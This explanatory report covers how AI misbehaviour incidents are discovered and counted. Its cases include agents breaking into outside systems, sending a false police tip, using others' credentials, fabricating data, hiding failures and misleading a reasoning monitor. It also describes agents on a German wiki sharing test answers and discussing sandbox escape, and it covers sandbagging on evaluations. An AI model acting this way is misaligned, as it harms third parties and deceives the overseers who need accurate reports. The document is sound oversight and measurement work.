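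The behaviour was therefore common under the right conditions, and Anthropic could have seen it in a few runs if it had known which conditions to create. The percentages are less certain, because the new exercise really is a simulation and the models' output described it as one before they did anything harmful.

Anthropic found that the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. But a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's references to a simulation misled the monitor too.

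### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, covers less severe events in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, probably during an evaluation, judging from TechRadar's count of such cases. The tip went to spam, and nobody discovered what had happened for 72 days. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact of the events minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

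The scan of 481 million transcripts had ruled out, as far as it could, further incidents as severe as the four break-ins. The false tip doesn't contradict that finding, because it was much less serious than a break-in. But the scan did not rule out a large number of smaller incidents, and some of these can matter a great deal to the people affected. A more convincing tip, for example, could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

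### OpenAI's published cases

On 16 September, OpenAI published six cases along with a procedure for disclosing such events, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag misbehaviour and ask OpenAI to make it public, but senior technical staff decide whether to do so. OpenAI can publish a case before it has found the cause or a remedy. By mid-October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune.

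In several of the first six cases, an agent could not do a task it was given and hid the failure. In one, described in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, a model needed earnings figures for a county in California. It used someone else's access key without permission, still failed to get the figures, and made them up. The main incident happened on 15 May, and OpenAI found it ten days later.

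During a test, another model had the right answer to a question about lakes but could not cite a source for it, so it uploaded its own file to the internet to cite. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the test to October 2025. OpenAI discovered the upload on 25 May 2026 and disclosed it in September, almost a year after it happened.

Agents on long tasks write themselves summaries so they can resume the work later. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, some of these summaries included instructions to hide mistakes from the user. In one summary, an agent that could not find certain historical data proposed inventing plausible values and admitting this only if the user asked. A test that graded only the final answer could easily have missed the deception, because the answer might have looked good.

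Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI detected this kind of behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.27% for the later GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement if the monitor was equally good at spotting the behaviour in both models. OpenAI warned that the six cases do not indicate how often its models misbehave, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

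Records from employees' ordinary use of unreleased models are much scarcer. OpenAI has described replaying a small set of situations in which a model had taken misaligned actions during internal use, to see whether new monitoring would catch them. The new system caught considerably more of the actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, a model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. Turning real failures into tests is worthwhile, but it works only for failures that somebody has already noticed.

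### DSEwiki: a record that anyone could read

In all the cases so far, the AI company held the most detailed records. The German wiki DSEwiki is different because its edit history is public. The site had received only about 20 edits in the decade before AI agents began posting there. The software developer Simon Willison summarises the timeline from the outside researchers' report. The agents began posting on 24 May 2026. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and started cleaning up what looked like spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst at the start of July.

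The researchers, led by the Nightingale Collective, published their findings on 4 September, 103 days after the first posts. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the agents had shared test answers and discussed how to get around their restrictions, probably during internal testing of their hacking abilities. They used 3,700 names, but this is not a reliable count of agents because an agent can choose more than one name.

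The researchers did not have OpenAI's logs, so they had to work out whose agents these were. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of the nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI often uses. About half the agents had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to Business Today (2026).

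Neither clue would be enough by itself, because Azure has many other customers and anyone can call themselves "OpenAIResearcher". Together they made a good circumstantial case, and OpenAI's acknowledgement the next day settled the question.

OpenAI may have known much earlier. Willison presumes that the activity stopped on 22 June because the company shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI kept quiet for more than ten weeks, and the 103 days the public waited overstate how long OpenAI took to find out.

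The researchers' success encouraged volunteers to search for more agent activity. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that by 10 September they had traced probable agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of the finds were a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not link most of the sites to any company. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers believe the newly found agents were a different group from those behind the Hugging Face attack, because the newly found agents had permission to access the web.

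A public edit history can therefore show what agents wrote and when, even if their developer says nothing, but not what task they had, which model they ran on or whether they were in training. It also covers only agents that leave visible traces. The Medicare agent posted nothing on a public page, so volunteers searching the web could not have found it.

### How the cases compare

The table shows how long it took to discover each event, and how much longer it took to notify the victim or the public. For DSEwiki, discovery means the outside researchers' report.

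| Case | Where it happened | Record that exposed it | Who looked | Discovery | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Public use | User feedback and early usage | OpenAI | 2 to 3 days | Within a week |
| Hugging Face | Evaluation | Hugging Face's own servers; OpenAI's credential alert | Both companies | 5 days at most for Hugging Face; 8 for OpenAI | 2 days after OpenAI's alert |
| Medicare portal | Evaluation | Old records of agent runs | OpenAI | 54 days | 30 days |
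| New South Wales bushfire data | Evaluation or training | Old records of agent runs | OpenAI | About 3 months | 2 days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Evaluation | Transcripts | Anthropic | About 3 months for the earliest | 3 days |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Evaluation | Transcripts assembled for METR | Anthropic | About 7 months | Before the public assessment |
| Philadelphia police tip | Probably an evaluation | Anthropic's internal records | Anthropic | 72 days | Public report in October |
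| File about lakes | Evaluation | OpenAI's internal records | OpenAI | About 7 months | Almost 4 months |
| DSEwiki | Probably internal testing | Public edit history | Outside researchers | 103 days | OpenAI confirmed it the next day |

Public use produced the fastest discovery in the table, and the only one that concerns a finished product with its normal safeguards. Hundreds of millions of people could see GPT-4o's replies, and the problem became obvious within a weekend. Faults that users cannot see, such as a biased hiring score, are unlikely to be found as quickly.

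Outsiders have learned the least about AI companies' internal use of their own systems. The cases that companies have published come overwhelmingly from training and evaluations, and what little is known about employees' everyday use comes from the companies' own monitoring. An employee whose agent misbehaves can stop it and carry on without reporting it, so the lack of published cases does not mean that little goes wrong.

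Live testing (evaluation and training runs that can reach the real internet, by design or by accident) has provided the most evidence about what agents do when they cannot complete a task. Several agents broke into other organisations' systems, invented data or hid what they had done. These incidents are good reasons to test products for the same behaviour, but poor evidence of how often it occurs in products, given OpenAI's hundredfold difference.

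The companies were also slow to search their records. Anthropic had held the transcript of its fourth incident since January, and OpenAI had held the Medicare records since June, but both began their large searches only after the attack on Hugging Face.

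## How much can logs show about rare misbehaviour?

Suppose a provider retrains an agent that used to break into websites, runs it on 10,000 independent tasks and sees no break-in. The agent may never do it again, or it may do it so rarely that 10,000 tries were too few. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

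(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03%. If customers run 100 million sessions a day, the clean result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 break-ins a day. To bring the bound down to one a day, the provider would need 300 million clean tests, equal to three days of customer sessions. A single failure among the 10,000 tests would raise the bound to about 47,000 a day.

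The formula assumes that whoever grades the tests notices every failure. If a grading model notices only half of them, the bound doubles.

It also assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful when testers run the same few scenarios many times. The security startup Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios, and TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Running each scenario 400 times would produce 10,000 results but cover only 25 situations. If a 26th situation made the agent cheat every time, the repeats would never reveal it. Gray Swan also warns that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

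### When test tasks differ from real ones

The bound applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. Suppose the pack size has changed in 1% of the glove-ordering agent's real orders, and the agent gets 10% of those orders wrong. It then makes this mistake in one order in 1,000. If the pack size never changes in the tester's mock shop, the agent can pass every test. After 10,000 clean tests the bound would be 0.03%, less than a third of the true rate. Ten million clean tests would lower the bound to 0.00003% and only make the provider more confident in a wrong answer.

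Testers can also overestimate the failure rate, because they often choose difficult tasks. An agent that fails 5% of tests full of broken tools and misleading web pages may fail far less often in ordinary work. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary work from the test results, the provider would have to know how common such conditions are in real use, and usage logs are the obvious source for that information.

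### Finding 48 cases among 9.2 million transcripts

Logs contain the real tasks, but somebody has to find the failures in them. Anthropic's search for break-ins began with a first pass over about 481 million transcripts, which flagged 9.2 million for a closer look. Suppose another company had the same numbers, and 48 of its flagged transcripts contained a real break-in. An AI reviewer that read all 9.2 million, recognised every real case and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others would still raise about 9,200 false alarms.

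Even a reviewer this accurate would raise about 9,200 false alarms (0.1% of 9.2 million), and only one flag in 193 would be real. At five minutes per flag, checking them all would take one person about 770 hours, or almost five months of full-time work.

The company could have the reviewer require stronger evidence before flagging a transcript, but the reviewer would then probably miss some of the 48. The company could also have a second model check the flags. If that model also wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless transcripts, and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, only about nine false alarms would remain. In practice, both models are likely to wrongly flag the same confusing transcripts, such as those of authorised security tests, which can look very much like attacks. Network records would be a better second check because they show whether the agent reached an outside computer.

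The number 48 also depends on what the company counts as a break-in. Vadlamani and colleagues illustrate this problem with COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer answered that a given risk score meant the same thing for every racial group. The two sides reached opposite conclusions from the same data because they defined fairness differently. A company searching its logs should therefore write down its definition of a break-in before it starts, including whether a failed attempt counts.

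### How many cases did the search miss?

Recall is the share of real cases that a search finds. The reviewer in the example found all 48 cases in the flagged pile, but recall would still be poor if there were hundreds more among the 472 million transcripts that the first pass did not flag.

The company can check for missed cases by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. If it reads 10,000 and finds no break-in, the 3/n bound is again 0.03%, which allows up to 142,000 missed cases among 472 million transcripts. To show that the search missed no more than 48, the company would have to read about 29 million transcripts without finding a break-in.

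A smaller audit can work if the company knows where break-ins were possible. Suppose network records show that only 200,000 of the unflagged runs had a working internet connection. If a random sample of 10,000 of these contained no break-ins, the bound would fall to 60 missed cases. But that bound holds only if the list of connected runs is complete. Anthropic's first search overlooked the set of connected runs that included its fourth incident, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

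Another check is whether a search finds cases the company already knows about. Anthropic's larger scan found all four of its known incidents, but a search that misses half of all cases would still find four out of four about 6% of the time. The four also came from the same partner's evaluations, so the scan might do worse on a break-in that looked different.

### Estimating the total from two searches

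Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A company can do the same with two searches of its logs.

Suppose search A finds 36 real break-ins and search B finds 32, with 24 found by both. B has found 24 of A's 36 cases, or two-thirds. If B finds the same share of all break-ins, its 32 cases are two-thirds of the total, so the total is 48. In general, the estimated total is A's count times B's count, divided by the number of cases found by both. The two searches found 44 different cases between them, so by this estimate both missed about four.

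This works only if B is equally likely to find a case whether or not A finds it. The table shows how the estimate goes wrong otherwise.

| Situation | True total | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The searches are independent | 48 | 36 | 32 | 24 | 48 |
| Both have the same blind spot | 148 | 36 | 32 | 24 | 48 |
| Each tends to find what the other misses | 48 | 36 | 32 | 20 | 58 |

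The second row adds 100 break-ins in which the agent wrote that it was only in a simulation. Both searches use models that accept such statements, so neither finds any of the 100, and the estimate does not change. Incidents in missing files also leave the estimate unchanged. Anthropic's first search found three incidents. If a second search had covered the same files and found the same three, the formula would have given 3 × 3 ÷ 3 = 3, which Anthropic could have used as a statistical argument that there was no fourth incident.

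The third row contains the less dangerous error. The two searches together have found all 48 cases, but the company looks for ten more that do not exist.

An overseer should therefore ask how the two searches differ before trusting the estimate. Two models reading the same transcripts are a poor pair. A better pair is a model that reads transcripts and a program that looks for unusual network traffic or logins, since the program does not depend on what the agent wrote. Both can still miss a run that nobody logged.

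### The same models in tests and in real use

A company that can measure a failure rate in its logs can also check whether its tests predicted that rate. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reported that, surprisingly, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning metagaming and defines it as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the story of the task.

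In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested whether six models respected warnings when acting as agents, and compared their success rates with their decisions in similar situations from production. The production cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in production.

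Hsu and Arnesen found that what models think a test is about explains their worse behaviour better than the mere knowledge that they are being tested. Suppose an agent has to clean up a disk and finds a note in one folder asking it not to delete the contents. If the agent guesses that the test is about respecting warnings, it will probably leave the folder alone. If it guesses that the test is about prompt injection, it may treat the note as a planted instruction and delete the folder to show that it cannot be manipulated. According to Infobae, attempts in which the model guessed the right objective succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it guessed that it should resist malicious instructions and 46.1% overall.

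Those figures could reflect differences between the cases, since an obvious warning is easier to recognise and to respect. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Success rose substantially when they named the correct objective and fell when they named a wrong one.

This is good evidence that a model's guess about the objective affects its test score, but weaker evidence that such guesses explain the whole gap between tests and production. The matching was approximate, so the warnings in real Codex sessions may have been clearer than the ones in the test.

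Models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in production, though this pattern is based on only six models. An overseer could therefore cautiously use the scores to judge whether a new model is likely to respect warnings more often than the old one. However, the scores would be a poor way to estimate how often either model ignores warnings in production.

Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks after staff saw new kinds of failure that existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. A model that keeps working on a task has more opportunities to do something unwanted, and a short test would not reproduce those opportunities.

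Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic considers in its 2026 risk report whether models could "sandbag", or deliberately perform below their ability, on tests of dangerous capabilities. A model might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Counts of models that write about being tested, like Hsu and Arnesen's, would miss any that recognise a test without writing it down.

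### Running a new model on old conversations

OpenAI has tried to get round these problems by building tests from real use, a method Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Suppose a man told ChatGPT last month that he was about to resign by text message. OpenAI removes identifying details, keeps the conversation up to that message and deletes the old model's reply. The unreleased model writes a new reply, and a grading model checks it for misbehaviour. OpenAI repeats this with a large random sample of conversations and uses the rate of each kind of misbehaviour as a forecast. After release, it checks the forecast by running the same graders on real replies.

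The method has two advantages over ordinary tests. As OpenAI points out, testers usually write their questions with a particular misbehaviour in mind, whereas the simulated conversations are a fair sample of what people ask. They are also hard to recognise as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to identify tests, it flagged at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each conventional test but only 5.12% of the simulated conversations, about the same as the 5.38% of real conversations it wrongly flagged.

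Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and registered the forecasts before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, before looking at the real rates. The table shows four of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

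| Category | Previous model, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. They were better at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. Where the real rate of disallowed content changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

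However, a much simpler forecast did about as well for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Many rates had hardly changed, so there was little to predict. Eleven categories did change by at least half, and the simulation was closer in eight of them. An overseer would most want a warning about the categories that change this much, but nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

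The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live product. They estimate that if the simulation had matched the product perfectly, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging for future versions, but an overseer reading a forecast before release could not easily tell whether the simulation matched the product.

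### What deployment simulation cannot cover

A simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. If the failure appears, the graders still have to notice it, and they may need the model's written reasoning to recognise deception.

Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 replies from real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kinds of misbehaviour. They also calculated how rare a new kind would have to be to escape the audit. They assumed that the audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. The limit was 0.00286% of replies, almost seven times the 3/n bound. A misbehaviour just below that limit could still occur almost 2,900 times in 100 million replies.

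Old conversations cannot show how people will use features that do not exist yet. If a new model can make phone calls, for example, last month's conversations contain no requests for calls. The main study also left out business accounts, customers who connect their own software, and Codex.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change the systems they work on. An agent may delete a file in one step and need it in the next. If the unreleased model worked on live systems, it could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones.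 It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That is a strong result for coding, where a company can save the whole working environment. It would be harder to achieve for the hospital's purchasing agent, because the new model might open a supplier's site that the old model didn't, and nobody would have saved a copy.

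Labs usually cannot share private conversations with outsiders, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time. An independent researcher could get a rough impression this way, but would need the company's help for anything more precise.

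### Forecasting failures before they appear

Even when no test produces a failure, some queries may have come closer to one than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast failures in much larger numbers of queries. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, rather than only recording whether it did. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers with access to those probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular harmful reply without waiting for it to appear.

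The table gives an invented example for requests to make a poisonous gas.

| Number of queries | Chance of harmful instructions from the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

If the tester asked each of the 1,000 queries once, the model would very probably pass. But the riskiest query becomes more dangerous in a regular way as the number of queries grows. In the table, the number of zeros halves with every tenfold increase, from eight to four to two to one. Jones and colleagues found that real models often follow a pattern of this form:

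−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

Here Q(n) is roughly the probability for the riskiest of n queries. The researchers estimate the constants C and k from the ten riskiest queries in the test. In the invented example, k is about 0.3.

Jones and colleagues tried forecasting rare misbehaviour in older Claude models, with queries about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the query-set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were that close, and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as a success if the true risk were 0.1% or 10%. Such forecasts could still help a provider decide which of several models that passed every test needs more work before release.

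The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, so the mock shop that never changes its packs would skew its forecasts too. The researchers must also name the behaviour in advance. The main results depend on a handful of extreme queries, so a different random sample can give a noticeably different forecast.

Engineers who want to fix a rare failure usually also need examples of it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing realistic transcripts in which a model shows a chosen rare behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat the simple baseline of running the model until it has shown the behaviour several times and then training a copy on those transcripts. For a behaviour that occurs once in ten million sessions, collecting the first few transcripts would take tens of millions of sessions on average.

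OpenAI uses AI agents as auditors that try to make a model misbehave. According to Infobae, these auditors have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and made up records without telling the user. Such audits cannot measure how often these behaviours occur in real use, but they give a company specific behaviours to look for in its usage logs.

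## What do counts of reported incidents measure?

Outsiders who cannot search a company's logs can still count the incidents that become public. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The rise could reflect more dangerous AI, but the count also depends on how many people used AI, what journalists chose to cover and which cases the database's editors accepted.

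### From news story to database entry

The AI Incident Database relies on human editors and published sources. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires an editor to identify a specific event, an AI system, that system's part in the event, some harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. The system counts as having played a part if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. The editors record allegations without judging whether they are true.

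The hospital's surplus gloves might pass these tests, since the hospital lost money, but newspapers are unlikely to report on them. The rules generally exclude errors that stay inside testing and have no further consequences. They include a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, the event counts if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

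The editors also decide where one incident ends and the next begins. They treat a lawsuit over an event already in the database as another report on the same incident. They could count the roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents left on the German wiki as one incident, or they could add a separate entry for an episode with its own date and victim.

The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, of which about 1,000 a day concern AI. Language models sort these into incidents, where harm has occurred; hazards, where harm plausibly could occur; and unrelated events. Another model summarizes each event and checks whether it is already listed. The monitor adds new articles to an event for four days, and later ones are likely to become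 a separate event. A story that unfolds over weeks, as the Medicare breach did, could therefore count more than once.

The OECD gives two averages on the same page, about 10 and about 30 incidents and hazards a day. The lower one fits better with Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which reports a recent average of more than 300 a month and a figure of 435 at the start of 2026.

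In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,500 entries. Those dated 1 December include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that asset prices could collapse, a credit-rating agency's stress test and a plan to put a data centre into orbit, all listed as hazards. One entry combines real attacks on the Canadian government with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in the UK. The real attacks also appear to have their own entry. Anyone using the total as evidence of harm should at least remove the hazards and check a sample of the rest by hand.

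### What the OECD asks people to report

The OECD is also preparing to accept reports directly from the public. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduced 88 possible questions to 29, of which seven are mandatory. The person reporting must give a title, a description, supporting material, details about themselves, the type and severity of the harm, and how the AI system was related to it.

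The framework makes the date, the country, the system's name and version, and the company behind it optional. This makes sense for a victim who does not know which model a bank or employer used, but an investigator could not match a report without a date or a system to any log. An optional question covers how widely the system is used, with answers ranging from "pilot project" to "widespread deployment", but it does not ask for the number of users. National authorities can make more of the questions mandatory.

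### Counts follow attention

Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. Journalists cover only some incidents, and people submit only some of the resulting articles to the database. Atherton and McGregor warn in their guide that wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting are likely to be over-represented. For example, a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance is more likely to make the news than a benefits office whose software underpays 4,000 people by €30 a month.

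The OECD tries to correct for the growth in coverage by dividing the number of incidents by the total number of AI-related news events. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference talk on the OECD monitor's data, reported that this share was stable even as incidents rose. The monitor's page now says the share has fallen.

Dividing the number of incident reports by the amount of AI news is better than using the raw count, but the amount of news is a poor measure of how much people use AI. If product launches and stock-market listings double the amount of AI news, the share halves even though just as many people have come to harm. The share is more useful for studying media attention, as in the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks which ones gain or lose coverage.

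Incident counts for recent years also tend to rise after they are first published. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database keeps updating its figures for past years.

### A study of 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) also uses the database to judge how well companies monitor their systems. It selects 480 of 1,365 incidents, keeping those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the oversight of systems in use and excluding scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes. Internal monitoring had detected 24 of the 480, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases had revealed the other 456.

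The study then checked the incidents against parts of the EU AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary US framework. Software searched the news reports and database fields for signs of compliance, such as words about monitoring, recalls or notification. For Article 72 of the AI Act, which requires monitoring after sale, the software found no evidence of compliance in 77.1% of the incidents. It rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant, compared with 5.3% of the others.

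This gap means much less than it appears to, because the test for Article 72 included how an incident was detected. A company that found its own incident had therefore already supplied some of the evidence of monitoring. Internally detected incidents also rated better under the US framework, but that rating was based on similar keywords in the same reports.

The ratings do not show that companies broke the law either. Article 72 covers only high-risk systems and probably does not apply to most of them yet. A company may also have monitored its system well without any journalist mentioning the monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues say that their method does not replace a legal assessment.

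The 5% figure cannot show what share of all incidents companies detect themselves. Suppose 10,000 incidents happen and companies detect 8,000 of them. They fix nearly all of these quietly, and only 24 become public and enter the database. Outsiders detect the other 2,000, and 456 of those enter the database. Companies would then have detected 5% of the incidents in the database but 80% of all incidents.

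Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably misses many incidents that companies resolve internally. A single company's decision to publish could also change the share of incidents recorded as internally detected. If OpenAI's 19 published cases all qualified as new, internally detected incidents, that share would rise from 5% to 8.6%, even if no company had improved its monitoring.

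### When reports double and use triples

Three quantities determine the number of reports:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations one year and 300 million the next, while reports of harm rise from 200 to 400. The table shows two situations that would produce these figures.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, if people report the same share | Year 2, if people report half that share |
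|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 300 million | 300 million |
| Reports | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Share of harms reported | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Actual harms | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Harms per million conversations | 20 | 13 | 27 |

The chatbot's harm per conversation has fallen by a third in one case and risen by a third in the other. An overseer cannot tell which has happened from reports and usage figures alone. Total harm has grown in both cases, which matters to a regulator deciding how many investigators to hire.

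Even choosing a denominator for an incident rate is difficult. Aviation has a natural one, and the AI Incident Database notes that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Counting AI incidents per session would give a conversation about a recipe the same weight as an agent's eight-hour coding session, although the agent has far more opportunities to do damage.

### Side effects that nobody reports

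Medical researchers have measured what share of drug side effects go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that compared the side effects researchers found with those that doctors and others had reported. In the median study, 94% went unreported. In the middle half of the studies, the figure ranged from 82% to 98%.

This range makes it hard to estimate the true number of cases from the reports. If a regulator receives 60 reports, the median implies about 1,000 cases, but the range implies anywhere from about 330 to 3,000.

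Incident reports may be a worse measure of harm for AI than for medicine. A patient usually knows which drug they took, and a doctor can look up its known side effects. A rejected job applicant may not even know that a model read their CV. A drug's ingredients also stay the same from year to year, while a provider may update its model several times a year. Regulators can compare reported side effects with the number of prescriptions, but they rarely have equivalent figures for AI use.

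An AI provider could measure under-reporting more easily than a hospital can. It could look for harms in a random sample of transcripts and check how many of the affected users had complained. This would miss harms that leave no trace in the conversation, but it would give overseers a much better idea of what a complaint count means.

### Crashes and miles

The US road-safety agency NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance since June 2021. Its first summary, published a year later, listed 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, 273 of them involving Teslas. NHTSA warned against comparing manufacturers by these totals because it did not know how far each company's cars had driven with the system on. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while some manufacturers mostly depended on customers to report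 crashes, so better record-keeping can make a company look more dangerous.

Comparing crashes per mile is fairer. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The human figures are less reliable for minor crashes. NHTSA estimates that police receive no report of about 60% of crashes that damage only property, whereas a robotaxi company has to report many scrapes that a private driver would ignore.

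The comparison between car crashes and AI incidents fails in two ways. A crash is usually obvious to the people involved, but a biased credit score looks like any other credit score. Miles in city traffic also differ from miles on a motorway, but they are far more alike than the tasks people give a general-purpose model.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when they could descend. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

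US aviation now has a confidential system for such warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds it, but NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares a report. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty. It does not waive the penalty for crimes or accidents, or if the pilot has broken the rules in the previous five years. The system has collected more than two million reports.

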